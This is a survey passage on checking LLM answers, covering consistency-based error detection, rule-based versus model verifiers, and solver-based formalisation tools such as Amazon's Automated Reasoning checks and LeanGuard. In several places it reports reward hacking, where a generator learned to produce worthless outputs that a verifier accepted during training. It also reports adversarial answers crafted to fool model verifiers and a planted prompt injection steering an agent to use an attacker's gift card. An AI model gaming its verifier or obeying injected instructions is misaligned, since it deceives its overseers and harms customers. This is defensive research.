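SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both assume that answers which agree are more likely to be correct. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested this assumption directly. They took 30 answers to each question, five at each of six temperatures, and measured how similar every pair was, usually by the share of words they had in common. They then compared the similarities in three ways:

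- A correct answer resembles the correct answers more than a wrong answer does.
- Correct answers resemble one another more than wrong answers do.
- A correct answer resembles all the other answers, right or wrong, more than a wrong answer does.

Only the last of these is much use in practice, because the first two require knowing which answers are correct.

The tests covered eight datasets in question answering, summarising and writing database queries, with models such as Llama 2 70B and Code Llama 34B. On average, all three statements held on every dataset. The first had the largest effect, but the scoring method for questions and summaries would produce some of this effect by itself. The researchers counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, and two texts that resemble the same reference tend to resemble each other. This objection doesn't apply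 to the database queries, which counted as correct only if they returned the right data.

Xiao and colleagues then used an answer's similarity to the other 29 as a measure of confidence. The AUROC was up to 0.85 on questions about a conversation, 0.80 on trivia and 0.76 on database queries. These figures are similar to those for semantic entropy, even though the similarity measure only compares words.

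The pattern was weaker for a model further trained on database queries than for one given only a few examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may vary less after such training. The two models also came from different families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. If the explanation is right, specialised models would be more likely to repeat their mistakes, and repeated sampling would reveal fewer of them.

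### Errors that repeat

Asking a model the same question several times can miss a large minority of its errors, even if the method works on average. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors it misses completely, which they call self-consistent errors. They compared the model's answer at temperature 0 with 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples match its meaning, and an inconsistent error if any sample differs. The number of self-consistent errors depends on these settings, since a higher temperature would make the answers more varied and some of these errors would become inconsistent.

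The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on science questions from SciQ and trivia from TriviaQA. For each model and dataset, they built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent errors. They compared four kinds of detector. One was a probe, a small neural network trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is right. Its input is the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

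| Detector | AUROC on self-consistent errors | AUROC on inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. It does poorly on self-consistent errors because a wrong answer with an entropy of 0 can at best tie with a correct answer, so the AUROC for such errors cannot exceed 0.5. Two results were slightly above 0.5, probably because entropy was calculated from ten samples and self-consistency was defined using more, so the answers still varied for a few errors that counted as self-consistent.

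Self-consistent errors also set a minimum false acceptance rate. Even the strictest cut-off, which rejects every question on which the samples disagree at all, accepts wrong answers that repeat every time. It cannot reject them without also rejecting every correct answer that repeats every time.

Tan and colleagues then counted both kinds of error in nine Llama and Qwen models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeating the question therefore finds a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes. Suppose a small model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and a larger model gets 160 wrong, and each makes 100 of its errors self-consistently. A check that caught every inconsistent error would still accept 100 wrong answers from each model, a false acceptance rate of 25%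 for the small model and 63% for the larger one.

All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not extend to the much stronger models of late 2026. We also don't know what causes these errors. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but leave testing these explanations to others.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a "safety gate" for medical use, on the grounds that an answer is more trustworthy when the samples agree. That is true on average, but a model that learned an outdated dose could repeat it in every sample, and the gate would then let the error through.

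### Adding a second model's internal signals

Self-consistent errors seem to differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This strict measure excludes cases where Llama gave that wrong answer only some of the time, so studies that count such cases will report more overlap.

Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better detector. They pass the question and the generator's answer through a second model, which does not have to write anything, and train another probe on its hidden states. If $s_M$ is the error score from the generator's probe and $s_V$ the score from the second model's probe, the combined score is

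$$(1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1, which the researchers chose by trying 21 values on separate validation data. Averaged over the models and datasets, using the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other dataset, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

Some of this gain may come from the second model being larger, not just different. On Qwen2.5 7B's science answers, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the score to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879, but the 70B model's probe scored 0.874 alone. When the second model was Qwen2.5 72B, the best value of $\lambda$ was 1, so the generator's own signals contributed nothing.

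The method needs labelled answers for training and access to the second model's hidden states. A company can get hidden states from its own models, and anyone can get them from an open model. The generator's hidden states are harder to get, because someone who uses a closed chatbot sees only its text. That person would have to rely on the second model's probe alone.

### Easy questions, every time

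Current models still give varying answers to simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, measures how often this happens. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They are grouped into 136 families of four closely related variants. Unlike SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy, the exam has an answer key, so researchers can distinguish a model that is always right from one that always makes the same mistake.

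The researchers tested 18 models and scored them in several ways. The top five gave the correct answer on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They scored 100% when one success within a family of related variants was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on this consistency measure with just over 92%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The weakest of the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chart scored 18.6%, though all 12 had at least one success in 98.5% or more of the families.

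A small error rate can produce a gap like that of the top five. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time.

The scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. When Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions, they kept only those that at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got wrong at least once in four attempts. They also preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. The exam relies heavily on pictures, too. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of the wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path, and 23% miscounted objects.

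Asking again would not necessarily expose all of the top models' remaining errors, even though they succeeded at least once in every family. A family contains four different questions, and a model might always answer three of them correctly but always miscount the mugs in the fourth picture. Repeating the fourth question would then give the same wrong number, and only the answer key would reveal the mistake.

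## How do fixed rules compare with a model as the verifier?

An answer key can expose an error that a model repeats every time, but a fixed program or another AI model still has to compare each answer with the key. Programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while models more often err by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions to both.

### The main kinds of rule

A format or range check tests only the form of an output. For a train time, it might require two digits, a colon and two more digits, with an hour no higher than 23. The tester has to specify the format in advance but does not need an answer key. The check would reject "25:45" but accept any real time of day, even if it is the wrong time for that train.

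Keyword checks have the same weakness. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which tests models on detecting money laundering, checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned enough of the expected features and patterns. Among 1,000 outputs from seven models, the check passed 84.5% of those with a correct verdict and 56.2% of those with a wrong one.

Exact and symbolic comparisons both check a model's answer against an answer key. An exact comparison accepts the answer only if its characters match the key's. A symbolic comparison uses algebra software to test whether the two expressions are equal, so it can match $x(x+1)$ with $x^2+x$. Both methods have to find the final answer in a long reply, so researchers usually tell the model to put it in a box, using a command in LaTeX, the standard code for typesetting mathematics.

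Unit tests need sample inputs and the result a correct program should return for each. Suppose a model writes a program that adds a train's journey time to its departure time. A test might check that 14:10 plus 2 hours 35 minutes gives 16:45. A program that returns 25:45 for the same journey starting at 23:10 would pass, unless somebody also wrote a test for a train that runs past midnight.

Real test suites have such gaps. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. When a model wrote new tests to fix this, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

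Logic engines and proof checkers also apply fixed rules, but to statements in a formal language.

### One answer written three ways

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked to find an angle. The answer key has $\pi/4$, but the model could also correctly write $0.25\pi$ or 45°.

If the reference answer is $\pi/4$, a rule that requires an exact match accepts only $\pi/4$. Algebra software can work out that $0.25\pi$ is the same number, but 45 is a different number, and the rule-based verifier in the study rejected 45°. A small DeepSeek model accepted it after multiplying 45 by $\pi/180$ and getting $\pi/4$.

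A programmer could add a rule for degrees, but would then need another to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", and so on. Researchers still use quite literal rules, such as the one in *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which matches three LaTeX spellings of one half with each other but not with 0.5.

### Rules and models on the same answers

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four math training datasets, and Qwen and DeepSeek models with 7 or 32 billion parameters answered them. GPT-4o then compared 8,000 of the answers with the answer key. On a sample of 1,000, its labels closely matched those of two people.

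The researchers ran three widely used rule-based verifiers on the answers from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They later added a collection of general science questions. These are the false rejection rates:

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math (symbolic) | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
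| math-verify (symbolic) | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

About 1% or less of the mathematics answers that passed were wrong, so a pass was good evidence that an answer was correct. This figure is not the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that pass.

The rules rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger generators. Huang and colleagues explain that these models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match. If that trend continues, a rule that works well today will reject correct answers more often as models improve.

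The researchers then had each model verifier judge first all the answers alone, then only those that math-verify had rejected. Math-verify alone had an average false rejection rate of 7% across the four mathematics collections.

| Model verifier | False rejection rate alone | Behind math-verify |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24% | 4% |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 9% | 3% |
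| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 4% |
| xVerify-3B, fine-tuned to verify | 5% | 2% |
| general-verifier (1.5B), fine-tuned to verify | 3% | 1% |

A small general-purpose model can be a worse verifier than the rule it replaces. Huang and colleagues suggest that such models overthink easy cases, which the rule would have settled correctly.

### What happened in training

A verifier that does well on a fixed set of answers may still be a poor source of rewards. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR problems, rewarding answers a verifier accepted. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with math-verify alone, and to 57.3 with math-verify followed by the untuned DeepSeek model. Adding the DeepSeek model increased training time by 25.7%.

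The fine-tuned version of the same DeepSeek model had fewer false rejections, but the best score with it was only 55.6. After about 450 training steps, the rewards rose sharply while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell. The generator had learned to produce worthless outputs that the verifier accepted, which is an example of the wider problem of optimising against a verifier.

The same thing happened on other data. With the Skywork-OR1 problems, the best score was 58.7 with math-verify alone and 55.5 with the fine-tuned DeepSeek model added. With the general science questions, a model's score on a science exam rose from 36.4 before training to 41.4 with the rule alone, but fell to 35.9 with the fine-tuned verifier. Fine-tuning does not always cause this failure, since general-verifier, which is also fine-tuned, raised the two scores to 60.6 and 45.0.

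### How easily a model verifier can be manipulated

Huang and colleagues also tested the model verifiers by pairing each of 471 problems with 13 kinds of worthless answer written to get a favourable verdict. The most successful kind fooled a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 77.9% of the time. Larger models were generally, but not always, harder to fool. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of these answers on average, while the version specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0%.

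Rates were much higher in some other tests. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B accepted about 81% of such answers on average and Qwen2.5-72B about 67%, while GPT-4o accepted 15% and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6%. So Qwen2.5-72B looked safe in one study and very weak in the other. A low rate may only mean that the testers did not try the inputs that fool the model. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be harder to fool.

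Verifiers that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning did better. None of six representative kinds of attack fooled either version of xVerify more than 1.1% of the time. When the researchers used the larger version in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's judgments. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a verifier more vulnerable because a misleading input can steer the reasoning before the verdict.

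### Rules can also accept wrong answers

The symbolic rules passed few wrong answers. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested whether a fixed program can be trusted when it accepts an answer, using fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many deliberately altered inputs. Ray wrote verifiers with typical programming mistakes, along with stricter versions, and gave both the same cases. Some cases were tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to another program, for example to schedule a meeting.

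| Task | Main mistake in the verifier | False acceptance rate | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Takes the first number in the reply as the answer | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | Checks that the required fields exist, but not what they contain | 86.9% | 0% |
| Short Python functions | Runs too few tests, and accepts printed text instead of a returned result | 55.7% | 0% |

For example, if the correct answer is 17, the faulty arithmetic verifier would accept "17 looks tempting, but the final answer is 19". Ray calls such errors silent because the verifier records a pass without any warning.

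Ray then added the missing checks one at a time. In arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the false acceptance rate from 83.3% to 23.3%, and comparing the numbers more strictly then cut it to zero. Ray deliberately put the mistakes in the rules and used made-up tasks, so the percentages measure how often such rules accept wrong answers, not how common those mistakes are.

Ray also tested existing programs. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic replies, all of which contained the right value but did not present it as a marked final answer. Whether these acceptances count as errors depends on how strict the task is meant to be. A stricter symbolic verifier accepted none of them and still accepted all 40 correct replies, but it could read only 76 of the 100 replies, compared with 90 for math-verify. Jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could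 not read any of them, so this result is no evidence that it can detect a wrong call.

A rule can also go wrong without anyone planting a mistake. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four rule-based verifiers using metamorphic testing, the method behind the consistency checks on chess programs. A verifier should give the same verdict when an answer is rewritten without changing its value, and should reject a rewrite that adds 1 to the answer.

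One verifier rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct number was below 10,000, and accepted every one from 10,000 up. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000:

$$\frac{|10{,}001 - 10{,}000|}{10{,}000} = 0.0001$$

Some numerical tolerance is useful in a verifier, because two correct calculations may round differently. But the same tolerance can accept a wrong answer when a problem requires an exact count, such as 10,001 ways to seat a group of people when the answer is 10,000. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a verifier accepted circuit outputs that were off by one unit because they fell within its tolerance.

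Xin also found many false rejections. The four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the harmless rewrites they were supposed to handle. The two lowest rates came from math-verify with different settings, and these two setups disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. With the default settings, 93.0% of the failures involved spaces or punctuation, such as a full stop at the end. Models do not produce all these variations equally often, so the rates in ordinary use will differ.

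False rejections can change a study's results. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a symbolic verifier to find problems that a model failed even though it could solve each step separately. Such problems made up 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, but 24–37% after the researchers removed problems that a model reviewer had flagged as grading errors.

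### Side by side

| | Rule-based verifier | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same output, same verdict | The verdict can change between runs |
| Auditability | A programmer can trace a verdict through the code | Testers have to sample verdicts and look for patterns |
| Coverage | Only the formats that the programmer anticipated | Almost any wording, including prose |
| Cost | Very little computation | One model run for each verdict |
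| Typical failure | Rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form, or accepts every answer that triggers a bug | Accepts a partly correct answer, or one written to manipulate it |

Developers can make a model verifier more repeatable by setting its temperature to 0, but its output may still vary. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used this setting with Llama 3.1 8B on fixed hardware and software, and describes the model's output as only "(almost) deterministic".

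Auditability matters most when something goes wrong. Xin could trace the off-by-one errors to a single number in the program, and changing that number would fix them. A model that accepts partly correct answers has no such number to change. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), for example, OpenAI's o3 accepted an answer that gave only part of a required set.

The accuracy of a model verifier depends heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, in which a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Stronger models with an answer key do far better. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared GPT-5 with exact rules on 95,072 attempts at exam questions whose answers are whole numbers. The rules could extract an answer from only 74.1% of the attempts, and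 on those GPT-5 gave the same verdict 99.31% of the time. In 351 of the 483 disagreements, GPT-5 accepted an answer that the rules rejected.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found a similar pattern with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with a strict string-matching rule on 96.6% of 1,770 outputs. Most disagreements involved replies that the rule could not parse, for example because the answer line was in bold.

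How much the choice of verifier matters also depends on the form of the answer. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of problems. When the answers were mostly numbers, the verifier made little difference, and the trained model's average score was 28.7 with the rule-based math-verify and 30.5 with the model gpt-oss-120b. When the answers were matrices, sets of equations and other complex expressions, the scores were 16.3 and 31.8.

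A weaker model verifier did worse than the rule on the complex answers. With general-verifier, the score fell from 13.3 before training to 9.5 after. Yet this verifier had matched human judgments on 83% of a set of disputed answers, compared with 6% for math-verify. That comparison put math-verify at a disadvantage, because the set included only answers on which it disagreed with o3.

### Using a rule first and a model second

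A rule can check answers first, with a model reviewing only those the rule rejects, to find correct answers that the rule missed. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two models review 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule had rejected, and both judged 38.5% of them correct. The rule's false rejection rate, which is a share of all correct answers, may be much lower. The most common causes of the rule's apparent mistakes were ordinary words in the answers and differences in formatting or notation.

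Let $a_R$ and $b_R$ be the rule's false acceptance and false rejection rates, and $a_M$ and $b_M$ the model's rates on the outputs that the rule rejects. The combined rates are

$$a = a_R + (1-a_R)\,a_M \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = b_R\,b_M$$

In the study by Huang and colleagues, math-verify rejected 4.9% of the correct answers on the MATH problems. The small DeepSeek model also rejected 49% of these, so the combination rejected 2.4% of all the correct answers (0.049 × 0.49).

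The formulas also show that the combination can never accept fewer wrong answers than the rule alone, because the model checks only the answers that the rule rejects. If the rule accepts 10,001 for 10,000, a better model will not fix that error. The combination also accepts any wrong answers that the model accepts, including manipulated ones. A developer who worries more about false acceptances could require both verifiers to accept an answer, but would then reject more correct answers.

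The extra computation can be small, since the model judges only some of the outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model added 6% to the time per training step and raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points. They note that its false acceptance rate is unreported.

Researchers grade current models by checking answers with a program first, then asking a model to review those the program doesn't accept. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tests 39 models and starts with a symbolic comparison. If this fails or is inconclusive, Claude Opus 5 compares the solution with the reference answer and its worked steps. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) tells the second-stage model that a program has already marked the answer incorrect, and asks whether a competent mathematician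 would accept it anyway.

Even a verifier that relies on a model for every judgment usually needs a small program to read the verdict, and that program can have bugs. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the program searched the model's verdict for the word "CORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", it recorded every rejection as an acceptance. The researchers noticed the bug when a model with only 1.5 billion parameters appeared to answer every trivia question correctly, even though they had read some of its wrong answers.

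## Can a model turn text into logic for a program to check?

Some systems split the checking between a model and a fixed program called a solver. The model translates the text into logical statements, a step known as formalisation, and the solver works out what follows from them. The solver's reasoning is reliable, but it cannot check whether a logical statement means the same as the sentence it came from.

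### A refund policy in logic

Suppose a railway company has this policy: "Customers who cancel at least 24 hours before departure get a refund, except on saver tickets. Nobody else gets a refund." A model defines three variables: $h$ is the number of hours between cancellation and departure, $s$ is true for a saver ticket, and $r$ is true if the customer gets a refund. It then writes the policy as

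$$r \leftrightarrow (h \ge 24 \land \lnot s)$$

This means a customer gets a refund if and only if $h$ is at least 24 and the ticket is not a saver.

A customer who cancelled a saver ticket 30 hours ahead asks the company's chatbot about a refund, and it tells her she will get one. The model turns this exchange into premises ($h = 30$ and $s$ is true) and a conclusion ($r$ is true). The solver then searches for two situations that fit the policy and the premises, one where the conclusion is false and one where it is true. If the conclusion can only be true, the answer follows from the policy. If it can only be false, the answer contradicts the policy. If both are possible, the policy and premises do not settle the question. Here the conclusion can only be false, so the solver rejects the answer.

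Now suppose the model overlooked the exception for saver tickets and wrote $r \leftrightarrow h \ge 24$.

| Situation in which the chatbot promises a refund | Verdict with the correct formula | Verdict without the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ticket, 30 hours ahead | Follows | Follows |
| Saver ticket, 30 hours ahead | Contradicts | Follows |
| Ticket type not mentioned, 30 hours ahead | Neither | Follows |
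| Standard ticket, 10 hours ahead | Contradicts | Contradicts |

The wrong answer about the saver ticket now passes, even though the solver made no mistake. The same happens if the model translates the policy correctly but records the customer's ticket as a standard one. The company can look for errors in the policy formula before customers use the system, but a model has to translate each new conversation while it is happening.

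### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing company, has offered a service that does this to all its customers since August 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper by An, Bayless and colleagues first released that November, describes how it works. Models convert a customer's policy document into logical rules once, and the customer's staff can inspect, test and correct the rules. When a chatbot answers a question, several models separately translate the exchange into logic, and a solver tests whether their translations mean the same thing. By default, the service gives a verdict only if all three translations agree. Otherwise it reports that the translation is ambiguous.

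In one of the paper's examples, the solver rejected a chatbot's answer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged valid. A park charges \$37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a \$10 processing fee, and everyone pays 10% tax. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits, which cost \$0.60 for each dollar of value, but using them cuts the senior discount to 25%. A senior with \$35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot answers no. The visit costs \$35.75 without credits but \$35.34 with 15 credits, so the senior has enough. The solver found this case and reported that the chatbot's answer does not follow from the policy.

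A verdict of "valid" covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid. The service reports its findings but doesn't block anything, so the customer's own software has to handle them.

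### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" but does not define accuracy. The closest figure in the research paper by An and colleagues is for what they call soundness, which is 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals.

Their test had 1,131 statements that followed from a policy and 558 that did not. The service approved 10 of the 558, so its soundness, the share of all statements that it did not wrongly approve, was 99.4%. A program that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, and one that approved everything would score 67%, because only a third of the statements did not follow from the policy. Soundness also does not count the service's failure to approve 962 of the 1,131 statements that did follow. Counting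 both kinds of error, the service was right 42.4% of the time.

| Verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 85.1% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| Model judges, three verdicts must agree | 5.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 6.3% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 8.8% | 45.0% |

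The solver alone seems to have added little. With one translation, the service approved 27 wrong statements, compared with 30 for the three judges, and the judges approved slightly more of the correct ones. Requiring three translations to agree cut the wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut the correct approvals from 317 to 169. A model judge strict enough to approve only 15% of correct statements might also approve very few wrong ones, so the table doesn't show that the logical approach is better than an equally strict judge.

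A low false acceptance rate may still make the service worth using, even if it fails to approve most valid claims. An airline that lets its chatbot promise refunds only when the service approves will make few false promises, but its staff will have to handle the valid claims that the service doesn't approve.

### Finding translation errors

Comparing translations cannot reveal an error that all of them share. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett instead have a model translate a sentence into logic, back into ordinary language, and into logic again. A program then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. This can catch a clause that the model garbles during one of the translations. It would probably miss the lost exception in the refund policy, though, because the text translated back from the faulty formula would omit saver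 tickets, and so would the second formula.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a system that works out the possible readings of a sentence from its grammar and certifies a model's formula if the formula is logically equivalent to one of them. The system abstains if the check is inconclusive. If the sentence is ambiguous, the certified reading may not be the one the writer meant.

Another approach is to err toward translations that are too strict rather than too weak. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) considers the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A model might translate this strictly, requiring both computers to present certificates, or more weakly, accepting any valid password or key. If the company meant the strict version, enforcing the weak one would let violations through.

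Acar and Goldweber have a model write several candidate formulas for a rule, and a solver orders them by strictness. The search starts from a formula that a model judges strict enough. It moves to a weaker formula only if the model judges that the extra cases the weaker formula allows still comply with the rule. If the model wrongly rejects a formula, the final one is stricter than necessary, so a violation can get through only if the model wrongly approves one.

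Experts reviewed the method's results for 20 security rules at AWS and found no unsafe formulas. Choosing the most common translation instead gave an unsafe formula in 5 of the 20 cases. Asking the same model about each candidate separately, without the ordering, also gave an unsafe formula in 5 cases, and it rejected every candidate in 6 others. The researchers then tried their method on 152 more rules and confirmed 3 unsafe formulas. There may have been more, because they inspected only the cases that a model judge had flagged.

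People can review the formulas, but they find it hard. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a user study in which participants reviewed changes to policies that control access to cloud systems. On the hardest part, they were right 39% of the time without help and 93% of the time with a tool that summarised in plain language which requests a policy allowed.

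### Splitting an instruction into parts

Many requirements have no exact logical form. An instruction might ask for a cheerful essay about science in under 200 words, and a program can count the words but cannot judge the tone. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built a verifier called NSVIF that handles both kinds of requirement. A model lists the requirements and writes a formula for how they combine. It writes a short Python program for each requirement that code can check and judges the others itself. A solver then combines the results into one verdict.

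The researchers tested it on 820 pieces of writing, of which 429 broke their instructions. All the verifiers in this table used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

| Verifier | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model judge | 347 of 429 (81%) | 2 of 391 (0.5%) |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 41 (10%) | 173 (44%) |
| Several model roles that debate | 117 (27%) | 60 (15%) |
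| NSVIF without the Python checks | 81 (19%) | 49 (13%) |
| NSVIF | 23 (5%) | 18 (5%) |

The plain judge did so badly partly because GPT-4.1 tends to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. The test suits NSVIF because every instruction included at least one requirement that code can check.

All 41 of NSVIF's remaining errors came from the parts that the model ran. In all 23 false acceptances, GPT-4.1 altered the text while passing it to the checking program, and the altered version met the requirements. Of the 18 false rejections, 12 came from the model's judgments of tone or topic. In four more, it failed to write a working check and then judged the requirement wrongly itself. One came from a requirement it had invented, and one from a copying error. Ordinary software could copy the text exactly, so the false acceptances look easier to fix than the errors of judgment.

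NSVIF is much less useful with a weak model. With GPT-4o-mini, it misclassified requirements in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, to check whether a text was about education, it might write a program that searched for the word "education". It rejected about three quarters of the correct outputs, and Su and colleagues rate it below the plain judge on a combined score. But their figures imply that it accepted only about 7% of wrong outputs, compared with 84% for the plain judge, so a user who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong outputs might still prefer it.

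### Checking actions instead of prose

Turning an output into logic is easier when the output is already structured. For example, an agent (a model that acts through other programs) issues a refund with a tool call that specifies the order, the amount and the payment method. A program can read these fields directly, so only the policy needs translating.

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call before it runs. A model drafted rules in Lean from the written policies of a simulated retailer, airline and phone company, and the researchers reviewed and corrected the rules by hand. LeanGuard looks up facts in the company's records instead of trusting the agent. In the paper's example, an attacker plants an instruction that leads the agent to use the attacker's gift card for an exchange. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card is not on the customer's account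 and the customer has not confirmed the exchange. The researchers also proved in Lean that the checking program allows a call only if the rules do.

In tests with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, while guarded agents made none. Guarded agents had no violations almost by definition, because LeanGuard blocks whatever the policy denies and the researchers used the same policy to count violations.

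A model judge that read the original written policies provides a rough independent measure. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded conversations and 6.5% of those in which LeanGuard blocked forbidden calls and explained why. The researchers audited the remaining flags and found both mistakes by the judge and requirements that the Lean policy did not cover. The proofs cannot reveal such omissions, or any error in translating the written policy into Lean.

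Sankar and colleagues also tested the agents against deliberate attacks. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also reduced success on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the policy in this test allowed agents to read records but not to change them. On phone-company tasks, which rarely require changes, the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. LeanGuard cannot stop harm contained in the agent's reply to the user. Attacks of that kind on customer-service and travel agents still succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

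### Does certainty require a fixed program?

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, argue that no neural network can certify its own answers, however accurate it becomes. Accuracy is an average, so even if a model is right 99.9% of the time, a user cannot tell whether a particular answer is wrong. A program that checks every row, column and box of a Sudoku grid shows whether that grid is correct. They therefore want a fixed program to check every output when people can state the rules exactly, checking takes little computation compared with solving, and violations have serious consequences.

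They support this with results from networks trained to solve Sudoku. One network, SATNet, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training data but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer digits filled in. Such specialised networks are poor evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which may rarely get a Sudoku wrong. But the argument about individual answers doesn't depend on these results, since it would apply even to a model that almost never fails.

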